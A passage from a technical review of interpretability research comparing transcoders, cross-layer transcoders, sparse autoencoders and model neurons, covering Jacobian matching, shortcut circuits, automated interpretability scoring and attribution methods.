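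$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The latents for the first three entries also changed, so that they stay off on $p$.

The sparsity penalty explains why, since on $p$ the faithful solution needs three active latents and the memorised one needs only one. An L1 penalty that takes decoder length into account also favours memorisation, because one vector of length $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.7, adds less to the penalty than three vectors of length 1.

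For example, let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and let the latent for the first entry have encoder vector (1, −0.6, −0.6), with matching latents for the second and third. On $p$, these three latents stay off and the memorising latent fires at 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is correct. On (1, 0, 0), the first latent fires at 1, which is also correct. But on (1, 1, 0), the first two latents fire at only 0.4 and the memorising latent stays off, so the output is (0.4, 0.4, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). If such inputs are rare, this error adds little to the training loss.

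Olah varied how often $p$ appeared and how strong the sparsity penalty was, and found that the product of the two determined whether memorising latents formed. Transcoders for language models also have a sparsity penalty, and their training text contains repeated passages such as software licences. Language models memorise some passages too, and a latent for one of those passages would be faithful. The text that activates a latent doesn't show whether the language model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

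### Matching the Jacobian

The Jacobian can tell them apart, because it shows which inputs each output responds to. For the first three entries at $p$, the layer and the transcoder in the example have the Jacobians

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the layer, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each depends on all three.

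Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians. Computing the full difference would take a lot of compute, so the penalty compares $J_{\text{MLP}}v$ with $J_{\text{TC}}v$ for random vectors $v$, which gives the same result on average, up to a constant. With this penalty, the memorising latent disappeared, but the latents for the first three entries were still slightly off.

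A transcoder could get around an L1 penalty by using latents with large weights and very negative biases. These latents are barely active, so the penalty on them is small, but they still change the Jacobian. The tanh penalty makes this harder. Matching the Jacobian exactly may also be undesirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for other things the neurons help represent. A transcoder that copied the small ones would be copying side effects of superposition. Olah calls the note very preliminary, and it tests the remedy only on this toy problem.

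While developing sparse mixtures of linear transforms, Lindsey and colleagues compared transcoders' Jacobians with the MLP layer's in Anthropic's 18-layer model. The match appeared to get worse as the transcoder grew. In their own design, each active unit applies a linear map instead of writing a fixed vector. Its Jacobian matched the MLP layer's much better at the same L0, and the match was more stable as the replacement grew. The rank limit accounts for at least part of this difference.

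A transcoder can reach the right answer by a different method from the model's. For example, transcoders trained in earlier work represented addition as a lookup table, with separate latents for cases such as adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can do the arithmetic. The lookup table is accurate in a sense, but it uses many latents for what may be a single rule.

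Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a Jacobian similarity of about 0.3 at layer 22 of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Nearly all of it came from latents whose encoder and decoder vectors closely match one of the layer's own neurons. The other latents, about nine tenths of the dictionary, together reached only about 0.05. This is a poor result for most of the dictionary, but a Jacobian only describes the effects of very small changes to the input, not what happens when a latent switches on or off.

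### Why a CLT gains by skipping a step

A CLT can also be unfaithful by leaving out a step between layers. Suppose layer 1 of a model detects A and writes B, and layer 2 reads B and writes C. A faithful description needs two active latents, one in each layer. A CLT can produce the same output with one latent in layer 1 that has decoder vectors for both B and C. The sparsity penalty is lower for this shortcut, even when it takes decoder length into account, for the same reason that the CLT merges copies of a latent. For a chain of $N$ layers, the penalty is about $\sqrt{N}$ for the shortcut and about $N$ for the faithful version. A per-layer transcoder can't take this shortcut, since its latents write to only one layer.

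The shortcut only works if C is predictable from layer 1's input. If C depends on many combinations of inputs, the CLT may need a separate latent for each combination. But the penalty applies only to active latents, so the CLT can use many rarely active ones with little added penalty if its dictionary has room for them.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, showed that a trained CLT does this. They set the weights of a two-layer model by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, detect when the inputs in a pair differ. One neuron in the second layer adds their outputs, subtracts 1, and is on only when both pairs differ.

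They trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table, and four of them detected the four inputs for which the answer is true. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but their second-layer latents used the results of the first layer, as the model does.

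The post did not show any inputs on which the CLT gives a wrong output, and one reader asked for some. A simplified lookup table shows how this can happen. One latent, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, fires on only one of the 16 training inputs, and three similar latents cover the other cases where the answer is true. On a new input with $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the original model's first layer outputs 2 and its second outputs 2 − 1 = 1. All four latents in the table stay off, so the table gives 0, even though it matches the original model on all 16 training inputs.

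Another reader asked whether the difference matters, given that a single layer can solve the task. Lange and colleagues replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solves the task, and the original model uses two steps.

### Signs of the shortcut in language models

Nobody knows the true steps a language model takes, so the evidence from language models is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with an average L0 of about 12 to 15 per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, almost all of a CLT's contributions to the predicted token came from latents in the first two layers, while the contributions from per-layer transcoders built up evenly with depth.

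Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, found a milder version of this pattern in Qwen3-8B. Their CLT has 360 active latents per token across 36 layers, or 10 per layer if split evenly, but the actual split is learned during training. Layer 3 received 13.8, although it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Both numbers fit the shortcut theory. But the early layers did not dominate as they had in GPT-2. The number of active latents per layer peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, and from layer 5 to layer 27 it closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct.

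These patterns can't prove that CLTs skip real steps, because merging repeated copies of a latent, as a CLT is meant to do, also moves activity towards the early layers. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a latent whose meaning persists across ten layers can look identical to a shortcut.

Their most specific evidence comes from the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 2B continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer transcoders, some latents promote forms of "sell" and others respond to lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list latents fired on 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering them in the negative direction changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up.

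The researchers found no counterpart to these latents in the CLT. Its graph linked the output mainly to latents in the first two layers, which suggests that the model simply memorised the licence. The per-layer graph suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorisation. The steering results support the second explanation, because the verb-list direction also affects predictions on new text. But this is a single case, and another CLT might have learned the missing latent.

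Lange and colleagues suggest summing the lengths of a latent's individual decoder vectors, so that the penalty for writing to $N$ layers is about $N$. They had not tried this, but a reader who had trained CLTs on Qwen 3 reported that it made little difference to how active latents were spread over the layers, possibly because the tanh penalty is already close to its maximum for a clearly active latent. Lange and colleagues also suggest letting latents write only to the next few layers, which would block the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

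### Testing the steps by intervention

If a graph shows that one latent drives another, switching off the first in the original model should change the second. Anthropic's researchers did this for every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared each change with the influence the graph gave for that pair. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and is 1 when they are identical, was 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

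The graphs are therefore a reasonably good guide to which latents affect which. But the correlation only compares rankings and doesn't account for whether an effect was positive or negative. The researchers also switched off latents one at a time, whereas VPD's training searches for damaging combinations.

Another limitation is relevant to the shortcut problem. When the researchers changed a CLT latent, they fixed the outputs of three consecutive MLP layers, starting with the latent's own layer. They did this to avoid counting an effect twice, since the change in one layer may itself cause the change in the next. But this also overwrites some or all of these knock-on effects, so the test can't show whether the original model needs an intermediate step within those layers.

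A harder test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers made matching changes to both at one token position, with attention frozen, and measured the effects in later layers. One layer after the intervention, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At that similarity, the error is at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ whatever the size of the changes, so most of it probably came from differences in direction.

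The two models diverged much further over the following layers, and the sizes of the changes could be badly wrong. The researchers suspect that normalisation is the cause, because the original model recalculates its normalisation factors after a change and the local replacement model does not. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they match the original's predictions more often.

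Per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) had similar cosine similarities. The per-layer transcoders had lower error one layer after the intervention, but the error of the largest ones then grew slightly faster than that of the CLTs. If shortcuts caused most of the CLTs' errors, per-layer transcoders should have done clearly better over several layers, but they did not. An average over many interventions could still hide shortcuts in particular computations.

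Many of the interventions in Anthropic's case studies succeeded despite this divergence, but these tests were easier to pass. The researchers usually changed several related latents together, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and made the change at the layer where it had the largest effect. *Circuit Tracing* concludes that its circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level, with much room for improvement.

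### A model whose units are known

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided the problem of unknown units by training a language model with sparse neurons. The model has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and they trained it on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 ReLU neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations on each token, so its output is a sum of at most eight known vectors.

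These neurons are also easy to describe. Given only a description of a neuron, another model was right 87 percent of the time about whether the neuron was active on a text. The figure was 61 percent for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss, and guessing would give 50 percent.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the middle layer's output and a transcoder on the layer itself, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. For each neuron's output vector $v_i$, they found the most similar decoder vector $d_j$ and averaged the similarities:

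$$\frac{1}{8192}\sum_i \max_j \cos(v_i, d_j)$$

A perfect copy of the layer would score 1. Random directions would score about 0.24, because each neuron gets the best match out of 8,192. The researchers repeated the comparison with other numbers of active latents and two other training methods. BatchTopK shares out the active latents over a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. These are the averages over three runs:

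| Method | Active latents | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 8 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK | 4 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK | 16 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK | 8 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka | 8 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

In the main comparison, the transcoder's similarity was 52.6 percent higher than the SAE's. Its normalised squared error was also lower, at 0.01 compared with 0.038. This is surprising because the SAE has the easier task, and an exact solution with eight latents exists. Korznikov and colleagues think an SAE can use any directions that add up to the output, while a transcoder also has to find the inputs that activate each neuron.

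In the other rows of the table, the transcoder still did much better, even though a different number of active latents or a different training method meant that its form no longer exactly matched that of the layer it imitates. These results largely address the concern that having the same form gave it an unfair advantage in the main comparison.

The transcoder reproduced the layer's output with an error of only 1 percent, but many of its units still differed from the layer's own. A cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the transcoder's encoder vectors matched the neurons' input vectors less well, at 0.564. These averages may combine many close matches with neurons that the transcoder missed entirely.

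The dictionary in this test also has exactly as many latents as the layer has neurons, an advantage researchers lack with ordinary models. All five layers have known neurons, so researchers could use the same model to test whether CLTs skip real steps. But Korznikov and colleagues only compared SAEs with per-layer transcoders on one layer.

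## Are transcoder latents as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features?

In the sparse model, transcoder latents came closer than SAE latents to neurons that are easy to describe. Ordinary language models have no known units to compare latents with, so researchers write a description of each latent and test how well it predicts when the latent is active. On these tests, transcoder latents have scored at least as well as SAE latents from the same layer, and sometimes much better. But the tests have weaknesses, and the most favourable result for transcoders comes from a comparison with one kind of SAE.

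### How a latent gets its score

Several of these comparisons use a pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). The pipeline runs the model over 10 million tokens of text and records where each latent is active. A second language model, the explainer, receives 40 of these places as 32-token examples with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description of the latent. A third model, the judge, then has to apply the description to new text.

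Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, added a test that needs no description, because a bad score might otherwise be the explainer's fault. These are the four main methods:

| Method | The judge's task | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | decide whether a text activates the latent anywhere | accuracy | 50% |
| Fuzzing | decide whether the marked tokens in a text are ones that activate the latent | accuracy | 50% |
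| Simulation | predict how active the latent is on every token | correlation with the real activations | 0 |
| Intruder detection | find the one text in five that does not activate the latent | accuracy | 20% |

One latent in the 2024 paper responds most strongly to the word "buffer", in subjects from chemistry to data processing. When the explainer was given only the strongest examples, it described the concept of a buffer as something that separates or protects. With that description, the judge scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When the explainer was given examples from the whole range of activation, its description also included zones, cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93.

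In most of these tests the judge sees 100 texts that activate the latent and 100 that don't, so an accuracy of 0.74 means 52 mistakes and 0.93 means 14. If the narrow description never caused a false alarm, the judge missed about half of the activating texts. The better description is a list of loosely related things, so a high score means that a description works, but the latent may still lack a single meaning.

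A wider sample of examples can also make explanations worse. When the explainer saw the strongest examples for a latent about food and leftovers, it found the pattern, and the judge scored 0.89 on both tests. When it saw examples from the whole range of strengths, it wrote a vague explanation about prepositions and articles, and the scores fell to 0.57 and 0.54.

A latent can score well on one method and poorly on another. One latent fires on words such as "is" in certain sentences, and its description mentions verbs that link a subject to more information. The judge could tell which marked words were right (0.9 on fuzzing) but not which texts would activate the latent (0.43 on detection), because such verbs are so common. Another latent fires on parts of web addresses. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the judge had to predict which parts of the address would activate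 it.

Human ratings of 81 descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Fuzzing scores also dropped, as they should, in two basic checks, from a median of 0.76 for a trained SAE to 0.51 when descriptions were assigned to the wrong latents and 0.55 for an untrained SAE.

However, detection and fuzzing are easier than identifying which ordinary texts activate a latent, because half of the test examples activate it. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of activating texts and rejects 90 percent of the others, for a score of 0.90. If only one text in 1,000 activates the latent, the judge accepts 90 texts correctly and 9,990 wrongly out of 100,000. Randomly chosen inactive texts also vary widely, so they rarely test whether a latent fires on a word in general or only in one context.

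Intruder detection shares some of these limits, but people can easily do the task. Paulo and Belrose tried it themselves on 56 SAE latents and found the intruder 65 percent of the time. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the latents and below 30 percent on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's ranking of the latents on the same task had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. Its scores were mostly lower than the human scores, so it was probably not relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see.

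### The blind rating of 2024

The first comparison used human judgement. Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both at layer 15 of Pythia 410M. They shuffled the latents, looked at the texts that activated each one most strongly, and recorded whether they saw a pattern. They did not check whether a latent came from the transcoder or the SAE until they had rated all of them.

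| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but apparently tied to a single token regardless of context | 6 | 16 |

The results in the first three rows are similar. The shares of interpretable latents are 82 and 76 percent, and with 50 latents on each side, the standard error of this 6-point difference is about 8 points.

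The last row shows a clearer difference. If the two dictionaries had equal shares of single-token latents among their interpretable ones, a gap this large would occur only about 1 percent of the time. The SAE in this test was trained to reconstruct the MLP layer's input, which includes a lot of information about the current token. The transcoder needs only the information the layer uses to compute its output, so it makes sense that more of its latents would depend on context. That also makes them more informative about what the layer does.

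This is a small test on one layer, and the raters saw only the strongest activations, where latents tend to look cleanest.

### The scores of January 2025

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, ran a much larger comparison with the automated pipeline. Llama 3.1 70B explained each latent from 40 examples, four from each tenth of the latent's activation range, and then judged 50 activating and 50 inactive texts. They scored about 500 latents per dictionary by fuzzing and detection, but only 50 by simulation because it takes more compute.

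The scores below are in the order SAE / transcoder / skip transcoder. A dash means that they reported no figure.

| Model | Latents | Active per token | Detection (%) | Fuzzing (%) | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 32 | 70.2 / 78.7 / 80.9 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 0.28 / 0.46 / 0.47 |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 64 | 67.2 / 77.5 / 81.1 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 0.30 / – / 0.42 |
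| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 32 | 72.7 / – / 83.8 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 0.35 / – / 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 71.7 / – / 79.4 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 0.34 / – / 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 75.8 / – / 79.6 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 0.35 / – / 0.44 |

The skip transcoder beats the SAE on every measure in every row. On Pythia 160M with 32 active latents, the judge made about 25 fuzzing mistakes per 100 with SAE latents and 15 with transcoder latents. Most of the gain there comes from the transcoder, since the skip path adds only one point.

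The lead is smaller in the larger models. On fuzzing it is about 12 points for Pythia 160M, 11 for Pythia 410M, 8.5 for Llama and 4 for Gemma. But the models also differ in architecture and training text, so four models are not enough to tell whether the lead would keep shrinking with size. Even the 4-point lead is probably too large to be explained by which latents were sampled. In the 2024 pipeline paper, the middle half of an SAE's latents scored between 0.67 and 0.86 on fuzzing, and with that much spread, an average over 500 latents has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

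As activations got weaker, the descriptions became less accurate for all three kinds of dictionary, but accuracy fell more slowly for the two kinds of transcoder, and the judge raised fewer false alarms for them. This matters because what an SAE latent responds to seems to change with how strongly it activates. Paulo and Belrose mixed one text that activated an SAE latent weakly with four that activated it strongly. If the latent responded to the same thing at every strength, the weakly activating text should have been hard to pick out, but a model did so 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

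Skip transcoders still have some of this problem. Quirke and colleagues show a latent that fires on Python code documentation in the top 70% of its activation range, but on all sorts of text below that.

### Probing and absorption

Paulo and colleagues ran two more tests from SAEBench, a public set of evaluations for SAEs, and found no clear winner in either.

Sparse probing measures whether a small classifier can recognise a concept, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review, from only a few latents. Averaged over the layers with figures for both, the skip transcoder scored 70 to the SAE's 67 on Pythia 160M, 72 to 71 on Llama, and 74 to 77 on Gemma. Similar scores are a fairly good result for transcoders, because they can drop any input information that the MLP layer doesn't use, even if a probe could use it.

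Absorption happens when a specific latent replaces a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should be active. Suppose one latent responds to words that start with L and another responds to "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the dictionary can use one fewer active latent if the "lion" latent also writes the "starts with L" direction. The general latent then stays off on "lion", so its obvious description has an exception that is hard to guess.

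Transcoders have the same incentive as SAEs to use fewer active latents, so one wouldn't expect them to avoid absorption. Averaged over layers, the absorption scores (lower is better) were 45 for the SAE and 46 for the skip transcoder on Llama, and 30 and 31 on Gemma. The SAE did better on Pythia 160M, scoring 32 against 41 for the skip transcoder and 49 for the plain one. These results are very noisy. In the first layer of Llama, the SAE scored 81 and the skip transcoder 5, while in layer 14 the SAE scored 0.1 and the skip transcoder 52.

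### Which SAEs the comparison used

The title of the January 2025 paper is broader than its evidence. Its SAEs were trained to reconstruct the MLP layer's output, but many researchers train SAEs on the residual stream instead. The pipeline paper had found that residual-stream SAEs score slightly higher than those trained on MLP outputs. That difference would reduce the transcoders' 10-point lead but is unlikely to eliminate it.

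The human and automated comparisons also held different things constant. In 2024, both dictionaries took the MLP layer's input as their input. Dunefsky and colleagues chose that SAE because only the encoder determines when a latent is active, and the result was close to a tie. In 2025, both dictionaries produced the layer's output, but the transcoder took the layer's input and the SAE took its output, and the transcoder won easily.

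Part of the transcoders' 2025 lead may therefore come from reading the layer's input rather than from learning its function. Perhaps an MLP layer's input has more easily described directions than its output. The 2024 test was too small and coarse to settle this. A better test would use the same judge to score a transcoder against two SAEs, one trained on the layer's input and one on its output. Until someone does that, the results support choosing transcoders over SAEs trained on MLP outputs, which is also how Paulo and colleagues word their main conclusion. Their further suggestion to consider transcoders in place of residual-stream SAEs goes beyond what they measured.

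Another problem is that the Gemma SAEs explained only 17 to 22 percent of the variance in the MLP output in the four layers tested with SAEBench, compared with 67 to 82 percent for the skip transcoders, so they may not represent SAEs well. Poor reconstruction can't account for the whole result, however, because the Pythia 160M SAEs explained 76 percent or more of the variance in every layer tested, and the transcoders' lead was largest on the Pythia models.

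The models were also small, with at most about 2 billion parameters. Google DeepMind has since released transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters, so a comparison on larger models is now possible.

### Scores for models that have learned nothing

A more basic worry is that a dictionary might score well without having found anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained residual-stream SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored 100 latents from each SAE.

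For the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random weights overlapped. In a control, the researchers replaced each token's vector in the trained model with random noise, drawn anew each time the token appeared, and the scores dropped nearly to chance. A random network still receives a consistent vector for each token and passes much of that information along, so an SAE can find easily described single-token latents in it. Bricken and colleagues had seen such latents with shuffled weights.

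The latents themselves did differ. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation, across its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires on only one token has $H = 0$, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has $H = \ln 8$, or about 2.1. In the trained models, $H$ rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers compute more abstract things. In the random models, $H$ generally stayed lower and did not rise with depth.

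Trained and random models were easier to tell apart when they were small, and most of the January 2025 models were small. The January 2025 comparison also used only trained models, so random weights can't explain the transcoders' lead. But a dictionary could still score higher because it has more single-token latents. The 2024 rating suggests the opposite, since the transcoder had fewer of them than the SAE, but that SAE was on the layer's input. Measuring $H$ for the January 2025 dictionaries would be an easy way to check.

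*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version, every decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The resulting latents nearly matched those of ordinary SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on a detection test and 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing.

This result is less damning than it seems, because a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random direction can still have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The encoder, which determines when a latent is active, was also trained. When the encoder was frozen at random values instead, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. Detection scores therefore depend on the encoder learning when each latent should be active, but they are weak evidence that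 the decoder vectors are right. The study did not run the same checks on transcoders, where the decoder vectors are half of what a circuit depends on.

### How much the scores depend on the pipeline

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same SAE latents repeatedly while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They then calculated what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between latents. A share near 1 means that a latent gets about the same score every time, and a share near 0 means that its score is mostly luck.

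| What they changed | Detection: Pythia 160M / Apertus 8B | Fuzzing: Pythia 160M / Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |
| Explainer model | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Random choice of activating examples | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Source of the text | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |

Fuzzing did badly in every test. Even paraphrasing a description changed which latents scored well. This is a problem because fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in 2024 and gives some of the widest gaps between transcoders and SAEs. Detection is robust to paraphrases but not to a new sample of examples. With either method, a single latent's score means little unless the test is repeated several times.

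Averages over a dictionary are steadier. On Pythia 160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four different sources of text. Van der Ben and colleagues are mainly worried about comparisons between papers that use different pipelines, and the January 2025 paper used the same pipeline for all its dictionaries. When they compared three SAE designs, the differences were mostly small, and a design that did better on one measure often did worse on another. Transcoders, by contrast, scored higher on fuzzing, detection and simulation in all four models. Their lead on the Pythia models is therefore probably real. Their 4-point lead on Gemma is less certain, because switching the source of text changed scores by about as much.

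A plain average also counts rarely active latents as much as frequently active ones. Paulo and colleagues used a plain average, and their transcoders had more latents that rarely fire and fewer that fire often than their SAEs did. Weighting each latent by how often it is active would show how much of a typical token's processing the descriptions cover. Quirke and colleagues used this weighting to compare ordinary skip transcoders with a version whose latents are either on or off. The on-off latents did better in a plain average but slightly worse in a weighted one, because a few of them fired all the time and made no sense. Weighting could also change the comparison between transcoders and SAEs, in either direction.

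Quirke and colleagues also sorted skip-transcoder latents by fuzzing score into groups that fired about equally often, then switched off one group at a time. Almost every group had about the same effect on the model's loss, except for two groups with very high scores, whose removal increased the loss more. Latents that are hard to describe thus seem to matter about as much to the model's performance as most others, so a low score alone is not a reason to leave them out of an account of the model.

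A description can get a perfect score and still have exceptions. One of the on-off latents got a perfect score with a description about the verb "search" and its variants, but one of the latent's example texts contains a "Search" that doesn't activate it.

### Whether later work repeats the result

The later studies most similar to the January 2025 comparison each differ from it in an important way. In the sparse model, the transcoder also beat an SAE on the MLP layer's output, but Korznikov and colleagues compared the latents' vectors with known neurons instead of scoring descriptions of the latents. They also note that such a small model cannot represent abstract reasoning or world knowledge.

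Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection on their four-layer model, with a language model as judge, to compare per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with the subcomponents from VPD, their method for splitting up a model's weights. The test did not include SAEs. Transcoders trained to match each layer's output scored about as well as the subcomponents, while those trained end to end to preserve the model's final predictions scored worse.

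The subcomponents scored that well only with a threshold, which counted them as active where their estimated importance was at least 0.1. Without it, their scores were much lower. The researchers justify the threshold by noting that dropping the weaker subcomponents raises the model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. But transcoder latents are also hardest to interpret where they activate weakly, and the researchers applied no such threshold to them. A similar one might have put the transcoders ahead.

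The intruder scores suggest that end-to-end training achieved some of its improvement in predictions by making the latents harder to understand, which is a problem for anyone who wants a transcoder that is both faithful and easy to describe. The high scores from January 2025 were for transcoders trained one layer at a time, and they may not hold for transcoders tuned to reproduce the model's predictions.

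## Are transcoder latents better units than the model's own neurons?

Like SAEs, the model's own neurons are an alternative to transcoders. They need no training, and together they reproduce the layer exactly. Transcoders still did much better than neurons in Anthropic's 2025 tests. Several later studies found neurons sparser and easier to describe than they appeared in those tests, but most of these studies did not include transcoders.

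### Dropping the weak neurons

Many of a layer's neurons are active on each token, so the full set is a poor baseline for a sparse method. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* makes a sparser baseline by setting every activation below a chosen threshold to zero. Raising the threshold leaves fewer neurons active, and these are easier to interpret because strong activations tend to have clearer meanings, but it also loses more of the layer's output.

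The researchers tried a range of thresholds for selecting strongly active neurons and compared the best trade-offs with their transcoders. Both per-layer transcoders and CLTs did substantially better than the neurons on reconstruction error, sparsity and two automated measures of interpretability. Describing a layer with a few clear units per token therefore loses less of its output when the units are transcoder latents than when they are strongly active neurons.

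The baseline could be fairer to neurons, though, because a threshold on activations ignores the length of a neuron's output vector, which also determines how much the neuron adds to the residual stream. For example, a threshold of 0.7 keeps a neuron with activation 1 and an output vector of length 1, which adds a vector of length 1, but removes a neuron with activation 0.5 and an output vector of length 4, which adds a vector of length 2. If Anthropic's models have gated layers, the threshold also removes neurons with strongly negative activations, which can matter as much as positive ones.

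Setting an activation to zero also causes avoidable error when a neuron is slightly active on all text, since a constant could replace most of its output. A transcoder learns such a constant in its offset $b$. The linear correction that Shabalin and Piotrowski added to their sparse layers of neurons can make up for some of this error.

Arora and colleagues at the research lab Transluce have a different objection. Anthropic's method uses gradients to find which units contributed to a prediction, and they say *Circuit Tracing* does not report what happens if neurons replace CLT latents in that method. This is slightly too strong, because Anthropic's researchers did draw attribution graphs from neurons. But they applied the threshold before tracing, so it removed weakly active neurons even if they mattered for a particular prediction. *Circuit Tracing* mentions that one could use MLP neurons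 in the same procedure and still learn something useful.

### Choosing neurons by their effect

Arora and colleagues ran a test of this kind on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured the difference $m$ between the model's scores for the two verbs and estimated how much each neuron contributed to it. They made these estimates on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and tested the result on 40 new pairs.

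To test a circuit, they left its neurons alone and set all the others to their average activations. If $m(C)$ is the result, $m(M)$ the result for the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ the result with every neuron at its average, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A good circuit has a faithfulness close to 1. For example, if the intact model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, the fully averaged model scores them equally, and the circuit alone gives a gap of 3.8, then faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the rest unchanged, which should give a score close to 0.

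On this grammar task, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. One reason is that the estimated contributions of hidden activations were more uneven. A few were much larger than the rest, so a small number of neurons could account for most of the effect. The important output coordinates were nearly all in the last two layers, while the important neurons were spread more evenly across the model.

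### How RelP assigns credit

Arora and colleagues' other change was to estimate contributions with RelP, which takes one backward pass through the model. Earlier work mostly used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs or activations. Integrated gradients took 10 backward passes in these experiments, and its estimates can be noisy in deep networks.

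RelP first runs the model normally on a sentence. For the backward pass, it holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had on that sentence, as in a CLT attribution graph. It also freezes part of the MLP's own nonlinearity. Swish multiplies its input $z$ by $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and RelP treats the second factor as a constant. The contribution of neuron $n$ is then

$$\big(a_n(x)-a_n(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_n}$$

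where $x'$ is the paired sentence. If there is no paired sentence, zero takes the place of $a_n(x')$.

In a gated layer, one product remains after the freezing. Call the frozen factor $s$, the gate value $p$ and the up value $q$, so that the neuron's activation is $a = spq$. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives

$$p\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial p}+q\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial q}=spq+spq=2a$$

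With $s=1$, $p=3$ and $q=2$, the neuron's activation is 6, but its two inputs each get credit for 6. Every gated layer on a path would double the total this way, so RelP halves the gradient at each such product. The inputs then get 3 each, and the total stays the same from layer to layer.

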